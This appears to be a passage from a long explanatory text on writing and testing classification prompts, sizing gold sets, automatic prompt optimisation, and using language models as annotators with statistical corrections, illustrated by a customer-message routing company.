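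It's unclear how far this applies to the routing company, because sorting messages is different from remembering facts about imaginary animals. But the company does have rules with consequences that aren't stated in any label. Suppose its guidelines say that a refund is late after 14 days and that late refunds go to billing. A model with these guidelines in its prompt can send a message to billing when a customer writes on the 20th about a parcel she sent back on the 1st. A model fine-tuned on old messages may have learned only to send messages that contain "late refund" to billing.

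## How is a prompt written and tested, and what labelled data does that still need?

If the routing company switches to prompting, its old annotation guidelines make a good first draft of the prompt. They already describe what each department handles and how to label awkward cases such as the crash during payment. The prompt also needs a list of allowed answers and a rule for messages that fit none of them.

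The company then needs labelled messages to test whether the prompt works. Suppose its most experienced agents carefully label 300 messages as a gold set, which takes five hours at a minute per message. The company uses 100 of them to improve the prompt and sets the other 200 aside.

The company runs the prompt on the 100, and somebody reads every wrong answer. Some errors show that the guidelines never covered a case, so the company adds a sentence. Sometimes the model is right and the gold label is wrong. Sometimes the model returns "Billing department" when the software expects "billing", so the format instructions need work rather than the definitions. The company revises the prompt and reruns it until the remaining errors are acceptable, then runs the final prompt once on the 200.

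Defining the terms in a prompt can greatly improve a model's answers. Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026), in *Augur*, gave models information about 50 real product and policy changes and asked for one of five verdicts: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate. Few people could guess what "segment" means here, and the models did badly. Adding a paragraph that defined the five terms raised the scores of Claude Sonnet 5 from 46% to 80%, Claude Opus 4.8 from 44% to 68% and GPT-5.2 from 38% to 66%. The paragraph also discouraged hedging, which may explain some of the improvement.

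In *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation*, Wang, Figueredo and colleagues (2026) used language models to label whether reports described a patient's condition as better, worse or unchanged since an earlier scan. One older system for this task started from a vocabulary of 8,752 phrases. The prompt in the 2026 paper is a short paragraph that names the labels, gives typical words for each, and adds exceptions. For example, "increased" means improvement if the problem was low lung volume. In an earlier step, one of the five models tested also needed an extra line telling it which two codes it could output.

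They tested the models on 1,975 labelled sentences from 500 reports. The prompts raised F1 from 82.7% to 94.0% for finding sentences that describe a change, and from 78.5% to 83.8% for identifying its direction. They chose one of five models using these same 500 reports, so its scores are probably slightly too high, though not by much with so few models to choose from. They then ran it on another 95,169 reports.

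### The size of the gold set

A score on 200 messages is only an estimate of how the prompt will do on the next million. If the 200 are a random sample of what customers send, and the prompt gets a proportion p of n messages right, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a prompt gets 180 of 200 labelled examples right, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.042, so its true accuracy is probably between 86% and 94%.

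| Messages in the test | Margin at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±8.3 points |
| 100 | ±5.9 points |
| 200 | ±4.2 points |
| 500 | ±2.6 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points |
| 2,000 | ±1.3 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. The formula also fails when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If the prompt gets all 50 messages right, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. A better formula, the Wilson interval, gives a range of 93% to 100% in that case. Khedar and colleagues used Wilson intervals, and for a model that got 31 of their 50 cases right, the interval was 48% to 74%.

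The margin applies to overall accuracy. A department that receives 5% of messages will have about ten in a test of 200, too few to measure its accuracy reliably. The company can label extra messages for its small departments and report their scores separately.

Comparing two prompts is also harder than it looks. Suppose a revised prompt corrects 12 of the 200 answers but gets 4 wrong that were previously right. Accuracy rises by 4 percentage points, but if the two prompts were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would still happen about 8% of the time.

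This is also why the company sets the 200 messages aside. If it wrote twenty prompts that were all exactly 90% accurate, and their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 95% on the 100 development messages by luck. Real prompts share many of their errors, so the effect is smaller, but choosing the prompt with the highest score always biases that score upward.

### How fragile early prompts were

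In 2021, a prompt with sensible instructions could still produce near-random answers if its examples were in the wrong order. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) put sets of four labelled film reviews into prompts for GPT-3 and tried each set in every order. With the 2.7-billion-weight version, changing the order could move accuracy from 54%, barely better than guessing, to 93%.

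They traced much of this to a bias towards certain labels, whatever the input was. GPT-3 was more likely to predict labels that were common in the prompt or appeared near its end. When the prompt gave three positive reviews and then one negative review, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. It was also more likely to predict words that are common on the web. When sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common types, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

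Their correction uses the "N/A" test described earlier to measure the bias. You divide each label's probability by the probability it gets for the empty input:

adjusted score(l) = p(l | input) / p(l | "N/A")

In one of their prompts, "N/A" scored 61.8% positive and 38.2% negative. If a review scored 55% positive and 45% negative (invented numbers), the adjusted scores would be 0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89 for positive and 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18 for negative, so the answer would change from positive to negative. In matrix form, the calculation is Wp + b, where p is the vector of original probabilities, W has the inverses of the "N/A" probabilities on its diagonal, and b is zero.

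This method needs no labels and raised average accuracy by up to 30 points, but it doesn't work for every task. *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out that when a task asks whether one text follows from another, putting "N/A" in both places gives two identical texts. A model will tend to answer that one follows from the other, so the input isn't neutral. The paper instead estimates the bias from a batch of real, unlabelled inputs.

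Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that an order of prompt examples that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. Adding more examples didn't solve the problem, and the "N/A" correction raised accuracy but left large differences between orders. Using a larger model reduced these differences on easy tasks. On film reviews, the standard deviation across orders was 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-weight GPT-3 and 0.6 for the full model. On telling subjective sentences from objective ones, it was still 7.3 points for the full model.

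Lu and colleagues also had a way to choose an order for the examples without labels. They had the model make up inputs, ran every order on them, and preferred orders whose answers were spread across the labels, since bad orders tended to give nearly every input the same label. This improved accuracy by a relative 13%.

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found that even punctuation mattered. The study changed only formatting, such as capital letters, spacing and the separator between "Passage" and the text. With ten formats tried on each of 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst scores was 7.5 points. The largest gap was 76 points, for a LLaMA-2 model with 13 billion weights. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points across a wider search of 320 formats.

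### How much of this remains

Some of the models' apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how their answers are scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 differently worded prompts on each of six benchmarks. Under the common method of comparing the probabilities of the answer options, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model instead wrote its answer and another language model judged whether it matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

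The older method had marked many correct answers wrong because their form was unexpected. On a maths benchmark, where the scoring rules already recognised equivalent answers, the results were stable under both methods. This casts some doubt on the size of the gaps Sclar and colleagues reported, because they mostly compared option probabilities and otherwise required an exact match.

If I were the routing company, though, I would hesitate to call it only an artefact, because the company's software also scores rigidly.

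If the model outputs "Billing department" and this crashes the sorting program, the customer's message is lost even if the model identified the right department. Many services now let a developer restrict the output to a fixed list of answers, which prevents this problem.

Two prompts with the same average accuracy can also fail on different examples, so two that are each 90% accurate may misroute different customers. When people checked a sample of Hua and colleagues' results by hand, the 12 prompts produced either all right or all wrong answers for only 73% of questions. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found a similar pattern in four open models, where one wording was rarely best or worst on every example.

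Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested newer models on six sets of multiple-choice questions, making changes that should not affect the answer. These are the points lost with the worst change of each kind, averaged over the six tests:

| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and other damage to words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
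| Stray spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the ends | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Personas, emotional phrases or added explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Stray punctuation badly hurt the small model but had little effect on the frontier models. Their biggest losses came from damaged words, which are mostly in what customers write, so rewriting the instructions won't remove them. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably made its results worse. Each test was run only once, so some of the differences are due to chance.

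The third row covers two familiar tricks, giving the model a persona and adding an emotional phrase. Judging by the figures, none of these additions beat the plain question for either frontier model. Asking for a chain of thought still helped Claude, correcting about 2.4 answers for each one it made wrong, but it barely reduced the damage from typos.

Example order also still matters. *Order Matters* (2025) found that good examples often gave weak results in a poor order. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that what models are sensitive to has changed, and that later models need fewer carefully made examples but can still react to phrasing, the requested output format and the available tools. In *Augur*, defining the labels produced gains several times larger than most of the losses in the table, so time now seems better spent on definitions than on phrasing.

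### The labels that nobody counted

Choosing a prompt with five labelled examples may take many more than five labels. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected that researchers often tried many prompts on a large labelled set and reported the best one. They called this "tuned" few-shot learning and argued that the labels used for tuning should count too. FLAN's best-template scores, for example, relied on labelled development data.

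One study tested how well a prompt can be chosen with only five labelled examples. The model had to complete facts such as a person's birthplace, with about 12 candidate prompts for each of 41 kinds of fact. To choose among them, the study put four examples in each prompt, measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer for the fifth, and repeated this until each example had been held out once. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones, closing 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. With the full GPT-3, the method found the best prompt 21% of the time, against 9% for a random choice. On smaller models, using 40 examples didn't clearly help.

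Some of the early enthusiasm for few-shot prompting relied on labelled examples that weren't counted. Perez and colleagues add that anyone with a large validation set could train on it instead, and should compare prompting with a model trained on the same total number of labels.

Testing needs far fewer labels than training. A fine-tuned classifier has to learn every department from labelled examples, which sometimes took thousands in the last section. A test estimates one number, and 200 labels give the same margin of error regardless of the model's size. The fine-tuned classifier also needs a test set. The company's 2019 project used 4,000 labels for training, 500 for tuning and 500 for testing, while its prompt uses 100 for tuning and 200 for testing.

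This reply works for checking that a prompt is good enough, but less well for finding the best one. Suppose one prompt is 90% accurate and another 92%, and on 8% of messages one is right and the other wrong. The company would need roughly 1,600 labelled messages for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But if two prompts are that close, the company can usually pick either.

Extra labels added about two points in one older study. Pitis, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosted Prompt Ensembles for Large Language Models*, built sets of prompts around problems that a model found difficult and took a vote over the answers. On GSM8K, a school maths test, this scored 85.2% with 200 labelled problems, 83.3% with only the examples in a starting prompt, and 82.3% with no human annotation.

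Pospisil (2026) suggests in *LLM Classification Is Feature Engineering* that, since testing a prompt requires labels anyway, you could label a few more examples and train a small model on them. He prompted a cheap Gemini model to detect irony in tweets, giving it a short definition. It caught 96.5% of the ironic tweets, but only about 69% of the tweets it called ironic were ironic. He then fitted a simple statistical model to labelled data, which estimated the probability of irony as 0.69 when Gemini answered yes and 0.19 when it answered no. He had 3,834 labelled tweets, but a few hundred are enough to estimate two proportions. The routing company could do the same to learn how far to trust the answer "billing".

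### Letting software write the prompt

Once a company has labelled examples and a way to score answers, a program can revise the prompt. *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used tool for this. The user writes a short program that states the inputs and outputs. For the routing company, it could be as brief as "message -> department". The user also supplies training examples and a metric, such as whether the department is correct.

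One of DSPy's optimisers runs the program on the training examples, keeps the runs whose final answer passes the metric, and puts them in the prompt as worked examples. If the program has several steps, the model supplies the intermediate results, so people need to label at most the final answer. In two case studies, this method and richer program designs together raised GPT-3.5's score from 33% to 82% on maths problems and from 32% to 46% on questions that require several searches. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a later optimiser, MIPRO, which searches for good instructions as well as good examples.

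GEPA does something closer to what a person does with a list of errors. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start with a simple prompt, a labelled dataset, a metric, a function that returns comments in words, and a limit on the number of runs. The program splits the dataset into a feedback set and a validation set, then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a prompt from its pool and runs it on a small batch from the feedback set.
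2. A language model reads the prompt, the outputs, the scores and the comments, and writes a revised prompt.
3. The program runs the revision on the same batch. If the score improves, it adds the revision to the pool and scores it on the whole validation set.

When it has used up its runs, it returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set. The comments can be as simple as "wrong, this should go to returns". Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people can add written explanations to the examples, so the company's agents could write a sentence beside each label explaining why they chose it.

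The program doesn't always pick the prompt with the highest average to revise, because it could get stuck improving one approach. Suppose it has three prompts and four validation messages, with 1 for a correct answer:

| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Prompt B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Prompt C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

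The program drops prompt C because A does at least as well on every message and better on one. It keeps B because only B gets message 4 right. A is best or tied for best on three messages and B on two, so the program picks A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. B may contain a rule about returns that A lacks, and GEPA can also merge two prompts.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts the model's weights using only a score for each run. They tested both with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on six tasks that included maths, following instructions and answering questions from several documents. GEPA did 6% better on average and up to 20% better on one task. GRPO used 24,000 runs per task, and GEPA used up to 35 times fewer, which would be about 700. This is probably because a sentence about what went wrong carries more information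 than a number. GEPA also gained 13% in aggregate, against 5.6% for the second version of MIPRO. The run counts don't include the work of writing revisions, and a developer with far more examples and computing power might do better with reinforcement learning.

Later tests gave mixed results. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on a maths test from 85.2% to 90.8%, while manual prompting gained 2 points, which could have been chance. Part of GEPA's gain came from format, because the new prompt told the model to give only the final answer and to use exact values instead of decimals, as the answer key did. This is the same scoring problem that Hua and colleagues described, and here GEPA found the fix automatically.

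*p1* (2026) reports that GEPA, with 15 examples for training and 15 for validation, hardly improved on the base model for mixed reasoning problems. GEPA seems to help most when a task has unwritten conventions to discover, as many tasks in a company's departments do.

Optimised prompts also may not work as well on a different model. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that a prompt GEPA had tuned on DeepSeek-V3.2 didn't reliably help other models, and hand-written prompts beat it on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The reported percentages are consistent with tests of only 36 questions, so the individual scores mean little. GEPA's prompts were also often twice as long as the originals, and the company pays for the extra length on every call.

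The number of labels varies, but it is closer to a gold set than to a training set:

- *MEMO* (2026) limited GEPA to 100 scored runs for each prompt.
- *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) allowed 500, with 50 validation examples from each of two kinds of question.
- *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) gave a light version of MIPRO up to 200 training and 300 validation examples, and described that as affordable in practice.

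All of these count under Perez and colleagues' rule. The company also still needs its 200 untouched messages, because a program that tries hundreds of revisions is even more likely than a person to find one that scores well by chance.

### The prompt engineer

In 2023 "prompt engineer" was briefly a famous job title, and Anthropic advertised a post with a salary of up to $335,000. Two years later The Wall Street Journal called the job obsolete and reported that interest in it on the job site Indeed had peaked in April 2023 and then fallen sharply. Models had become better at understanding plain requests, and companies were training ordinary staff to write prompts. Software engineers and people who know the task now do most of the work, and much of it is similar to what managers of annotators did in 2019.

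## Can a language model replace the human annotators?

Once the routing company has a prompt that sorts messages well, it can also use the model as an annotator. Sometimes the labels are the final product, as when the company has the model mark which of last year's 10,000 complaints were hostile, to see whether hostility rose after a price increase. The company can also use the labels as training data. For example, it might have the model sort 5,000 messages by department and then fine-tune BERT on them, as it once did with messages labelled by crowd workers.

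A model trained on thousands of labels can learn the right rule despite many random mistakes in them. But a statistic calculated directly from the labels includes every mistake, and probably nobody will notice, because nobody reads the messages.

### GPT-3 as an annotator

In *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?* (2021), Wang, Liu and colleagues used GPT-3 to label training data for smaller models such as RoBERTa. They gave GPT-3 a few labelled examples in a prompt and had it label up to 5,120 texts for each of nine tasks. They priced a human label for a short text at $0.11, based on Google's rates. A GPT-3 label for a short film review cost about $0.002.

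On the film reviews, $1.10 worth of GPT-3 labels produced as accurate a model as $27.50 worth of human labels, a saving of 96%. On most other tasks the saving was 50% to 75%. These savings applied to small budgets. With large budgets, human labels produced better models because they were individually more accurate. Wang and colleagues used the labels that came with each dataset rather than hiring annotators, and assumed each label had cost $0.11. This probably made human labels look like better value than they were, since a published label often combines several people's judgements.

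The smaller models were often more accurate than GPT-3 itself. This is less strange than it sounds. If GPT-3 sends nine complaints about double charges to billing and a tenth to technical support, a small model trained on all ten will tend to send them all to billing. Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions,

error of the small model ≤ 2 / (c − 1) × error of GPT-3

where c depends on the data and on GPT-3's error rate in its worst category. If c is 5, the small model makes at most half as many errors. But c can't exceed 1 divided by that worst error rate, so if GPT-3 gets a whole category wrong, c is at most 1 and the guarantee disappears. Training can remove scattered mistakes but not consistent ones.

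Ding, Qin and colleagues (2022) used a later version of GPT-3 in *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?* and found that the results depended heavily on the task. They trained BERT on each set of labels and tested it on human-labelled data. They estimated the cost of human annotation from interviews with linguists and professional annotators.

| Task | Labels used to train BERT | Cost of labels | BERT's score |
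|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (2 categories) | 3,000 from GPT-3 | $11 | 87.8 |
| | 6,000 from GPT-3 | $23 | 89.3 |
| | 3,000 from people | $221 to $300 | 88.5 |
| Relation between two named things (64 categories) | 384 from GPT-3 | $25 to $29 | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| | 704 from people | $101 to $200 | 34.2 |
| Names in texts about AI (14 types) | 100 from GPT-3 | $15 | 23.1 |
| | 100 from people | $17 to $43 | 42.0 |

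The scores for relations are very bad. With two of the five prompts that Ding and colleagues tried, they are exactly what BERT would get by giving every sentence the same relation. The prompt had room for only one example of each relation, and GPT-3 apparently couldn't distinguish all 64.

Ding and colleagues avoided this problem by reversing the task. They gave GPT-3 a relation, such as "head of government", and had it write sentences expressing that relation. Training on 12,800 of these sentences, which cost $99, raised BERT's score to 67.7. Training on the same number of human labels gave a score of 85.0, but those labels would have cost at least $1,828.

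### ChatGPT and the crowd

The best-known comparison, *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023), is about labels as a final product. It used 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about how social media companies moderate posts. The tasks included deciding whether a text was relevant, what its topic was, and what position it took on a US law. Trained political science students labelled the texts using a codebook. The researchers then gave the same codebook to ChatGPT, with no examples, and to Mechanical Turk workers in the United States with good records.

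On average, ChatGPT matched the students' labels about 25 percentage points more often than the crowd workers did. Each ChatGPT label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the crowd workers' price. At those prices, labelling each of the routing company's 5,000 messages once would cost about $15 with ChatGPT and $450 with crowd workers.

ChatGPT beat the crowd workers by 25 points, but it still wasn't accurate. On the yes-or-no question of relevance, it matched the students between 59% and 83% of the time, depending on the dataset. The 59% was for tweets from 2023, and Gilardi and colleagues attribute it to a prompt that included no examples of tweets about particular users' suspensions. Models have improved since, and GPT-6 Luna reached 84% on similar tweets in Denney and DiGiuseppe's test.

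The texts were also easier than average. Gilardi and colleagues measured accuracy only where both students had chosen the same label. The students agreed about 79% of the time, so the test left out roughly a fifth of the labels, presumably the hardest.

The students' labels were a better standard for scoring ChatGPT than the crowd's. Suppose a crowd worker gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right, a model gets 90% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model and the worker will agree on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the questions. A model that copied all the worker's answers would be right only 70% of the time but agree with the worker on every question, so scoring by agreement with the crowd would favour the worse model.

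Agreement between two runs of the same model is even less useful as evidence of accuracy, because both runs share the model's mistakes, whereas two people judge each text separately. A program that labelled every tweet "irrelevant" would have 100% agreement between runs. ChatGPT gave the same label twice for 91% of texts at its default setting and 97% at a less random one. Pairs of students agreed on 79% of texts, and pairs of crowd workers on 56%.

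By then, some crowd workers were using chatbots too. In June 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss university, paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from the workers' keystrokes and summaries that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Workers may be less tempted to do so when choosing labels, which is less work than writing summaries, and it's unclear how many of Gilardi and colleagues' workers did. If many did, the crowd's labels would have been closer to ChatGPT's, so chatbot use can't explain the gap between them. It is a bigger problem for anyone who buys crowd labels to check a model, since a chatbot's labels may repeat the model's mistakes and so hide them. The routing company would do better to have its own agents label the gold set.

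### How accurate labels can give a wrong answer

A model can agree with the experts on nearly every message and still lead the company to a wrong conclusion. Suppose the company wants to know whether customers who write from its app are more hostile than those who write from its website. It has 1,000 messages from each, and 20% of both groups are actually hostile. The model labels the website messages perfectly. But app messages tend to be short and blunt, and the model wrongly marks a tenth of the non-hostile ones as hostile. As a result, it labels 28% of the app messages hostile, compared with 20% of the website messages.

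That difference is more than four standard errors, so it would pass an ordinary test of statistical significance. The model labelled 96% of the messages correctly, but all its mistakes fell on one side of the comparison. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) likewise warns that labels with 95% accuracy can badly bias a result if the errors are related to what the researcher is studying.

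In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often this happens. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science datasets and had 18 language models redo them with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They also wrote 2,361 hypotheses that a researcher might test with these labels. One was that Conservative manifestos in Britain take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones.

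They tested every hypothesis twice, once with the human labels and once with a model's. If only one test found a statistically significant difference, or the two found differences in opposite directions, they counted the model's conclusion as wrong. These are the error rates for the best and worst of the 18 models:

| Error | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a difference where the human labels show none | 26.3% | 25.8% |
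| Missing a difference that the human labels show | 31.7% | 59.1% |
| Finding a difference in the wrong direction | 4.3% | 15.7% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31.2% | 50.3% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. For GPT-4o it is (26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3) / 2, or about 31%. Labels chosen at random had a risk of 52.6%, and the smallest models were hardly better. Even when GPT-4o found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size was off by about 40% on average.

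The risk of a wrong conclusion varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology. High accuracy didn't reliably prevent errors. On one task, some labels with an F1 score of 0.96 still led to the wrong conclusion 16% of the time.

The headline figure may sound worse than it is. For some of the wrong conclusions, the result fell just on one side of the usual threshold for significance with human labels and just on the other with the model's. The rate of false positives came close to 70% near that threshold, although many errors happened far from it. Researchers commonly design studies that will miss a real effect 20% of the time, so missing 32% isn't outrageous. The false positives are harder to excuse, because a test at the usual threshold should produce them about 5% of the time. GPT-4o was the strongest model tested and is now more than two years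 old, so current models would presumably do better.

Dishonest researchers could produce false results even more often by choosing among models and prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. For 68.3% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. Someone could try a dozen prompts and report only the one that gave the result they wanted, and a reader couldn't tell. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers publicly commit to a model and prompt in advance and report all the combinations they try.

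They also looked at what reduces honest mistakes. Larger models helped, but with diminishing returns. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion weights lowered the risk for Meta's Llama by only 5 points. Picking the model that did best on a human-labelled sample lowered the risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o. The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the variation their statistical analysis explained. This figure slightly understates the effect of prompts, because the analysis counted accuracy separately, and a good prompt helps mainly by raising accuracy.

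Using fewer labels, all from people, was the most effective measure. With 100 hand-labelled texts, the false positive rate was around 10%. With 1,000 hand-labelled texts, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%.

A second model is a poor substitute for hand labels. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) argues that even frontier models disagree enough for the choice of model to change a study's result. Models that agree may still be wrong. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) notes that different models often make the same mistakes.

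### Correcting the result with a small sample

A team can combine 10,000 cheap labels from a model with 200 good ones from people. If people label a random sample of the texts that the model labelled, the team can use that sample to estimate the model's error and subtract it from the result. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave a general method for this, based on an old idea from survey sampling.

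Suppose the model marks 30% of the company's 10,000 complaints as hostile. The company's agents then label 200 complaints, picked at random. The model marks 32% of these as hostile and the agents mark 26%, so the model overcounts by 6 points. The corrected estimate is 30 − 6 = 24%. As a formula, it is

corrected share = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)

The first sum runs over all N = 10,000 complaints, and f is 1 if the model marks a complaint as hostile and 0 if it doesn't. The second sum runs over the n = 200 complaints that the agents labelled, and y is the agent's label.

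The answer is lower than the agents' own figure of 26% because it corrects for a sample that seems, by chance, to contain slightly too many hostile complaints. The model marked 32% of the sample as hostile, but only 30% of all the complaints.

The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(σ²(f − y) / n + σ²(f) / N)

where σ² means the variance. To calculate it, the company has to know how often the model and the agents disagreed. Say that in the sample of 200 the model wrongly marked 16 complaints as hostile and missed 4. The margin is then 4.4 points. With the agents' 200 labels alone it would be 6.1 points, and the company would need about 380 hand labels to get it down to 4.4. The model's uncorrected 30% would have a margin of only 0.9 points, which looks wonderfully precise but excludes the better estimate of 24%.

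This only helps if the model is fairly accurate. If it had marked 26 non-complaints as complaints and missed 14 real complaints, it would still overcount by 6 points, but the margin of error would be 6.2 points, slightly wider than without the model. In this example, a model with 90% accuracy nearly doubles the value of the hand labels, while one with 80% accuracy doesn't help.

Comparisons between groups need a more elaborate version. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed one called design-based supervised learning. The company first picks the complaints for hand labelling at random, so that it knows each one's probability of selection, π. It then does the following:

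1. It splits all the complaints into groups, for example five.
2. For each group, it fits a small statistical model on the hand-labelled complaints in the other groups. This model predicts the agent's label from the language model's label and anything else that might help, such as whether the message came from the app. Call the prediction g.
3. It gives every complaint a corrected value. If nobody labelled the complaint by hand, the value is g. If an agent did, it is g + (y − g) / π.
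4. It compares the groups, or runs whatever analysis it had planned, using the corrected values in place of labels.

With 200 complaints labelled by hand out of 10,000, π is 0.02, so dividing by it multiplies by 50. If g is 0.7 for a complaint and an agent labels it not hostile, its corrected value is 0.7 + 50 × (0 − 0.7) = −34.3. This value is meaningless for a single complaint, but the complaint stands in for about 50 similar ones that nobody checked, and the corrected values are right on average. In the comparison of app and website messages, the hand labels would show that the model overcounts hostility in only one group, and the correction would remove the false difference, apart from sampling error.

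Egami and colleagues tested this on 18 datasets. In one, a language model identified misinformation with 77.6% accuracy. They repeatedly estimated the proportion of misinformation, each time with a 95% confidence interval. The intervals contained the true proportion only 0.6% of the time when they were based on the model's labels alone, but 96.2% of the time with 100 hand labels and the correction.

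The sampling matters more than the arithmetic, because the correction could be wrong if the agents labelled only the complaints that looked interesting, or the first 200 in the file. The agents' labels also have to be right, and the method assumes that all the texts are available when sampling starts. If the company keeps labelling until the margin of error looks small enough, the ordinary confidence interval is no longer guaranteed to be valid. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* offers intervals that remain valid in this case. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software packages for making such corrections.

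A cruder correction, such as adjusting for the model's measured error rates, can fail. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that model labels of online conversations created false patterns, such as making it look as if addressing someone as "you" led conversations to escalate. These patterns remained after the adjustment, even though the model's labels agreed well with human labels. The paper advises drawing the human-labelled sample so that it covers the parts of a conversation that the finding depends on.

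None of this helps with individual messages, either. The company can correct its estimate of how many complaints are about billing, but that doesn't redirect the complaints that were sent to the wrong place.

Baumann and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning and a related method and found both disappointing. The corrections cut false positives sharply, but they raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels. This is partly because an accurate margin of error is wide when there are few hand labels, so many real differences fall inside it. A more serious problem is that with 1,000 hand labels, those labels alone did better on average than any correction.

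*Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) found more favourable results with newer models. It tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B on datasets about news, hate speech and protests. Each model returned probabilities instead of single labels. Design-based supervised learning with these probabilities had 8% to 21% less error than the same hand labels alone, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. If error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, this is equivalent to having roughly 20% to 60% more hand labels. Simple subtraction with single labels was slightly worse than hand labels alone on hate speech and protests, whichever model was used. The correction is therefore worth using, but it saves less than half of the hand labelling.

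### Training a small model on the labels

When the labels are training data, a large model can use a few human examples to label many more. Training a smaller model on those outputs is called distillation. It suits a company that doesn't want to pay for a large model to process every customer message.

Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, tested this on named-entity recognition, the task of finding the names in a text and marking what type of thing each refers to. Names are harder to label than sentiment because the annotator has to get the type and the exact start and end of each one right. The researchers used sentences about five subjects, including music, politics and AI.

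For each subject, they put 100 human-labelled sentences in a prompt and had DeepSeek-V3 label 2,000 more, half of them those most similar to the human-labelled ones and half random. They then ran three more prompts on the half of the labelled sentences where DeepSeek's probabilities for the names were lowest. The first removed false names, the second added missing names and the third fixed wrong types. Finally, they trained BERT on the 2,000 sentences.

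| Method | Average F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek, no examples in the prompt | 62.2 |
| DeepSeek, 100 examples | 79.4 |
| DeepSeek, 100 examples and the three checks | 81.9 |
| BERT trained on DeepSeek's labels | 83.0 |
| BERT trained on DeepSeek's labels after the checks | 84.8 |

BERT beat the model that had labelled its training data, as RoBERTa had sometimes done in 2021. The best earlier method in Zhang and colleagues' comparison scored 78.5. They also varied the number of human-labelled examples from 0 to 300 for two of the subjects, AI and literature. BERT's score rose quickly up to about 75 to 100 examples and hardly at all after that. Labelling more than about 2,500 sentences with DeepSeek didn't help much either.

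Four years earlier, Ding and colleagues had used GPT-3 to label sentences from the same AI dataset. BERT scored 23.1 when trained on those labels, compared with 79.9 when trained on DeepSeek's. The comparison isn't fair, because Ding and colleagues had only 100 sentences to train on and prompted GPT-3 differently, but the gap is large. The choice of labelling model still matters. GPT-4o was the best annotator, and a Qwen model with 7 billion weights did much worse.

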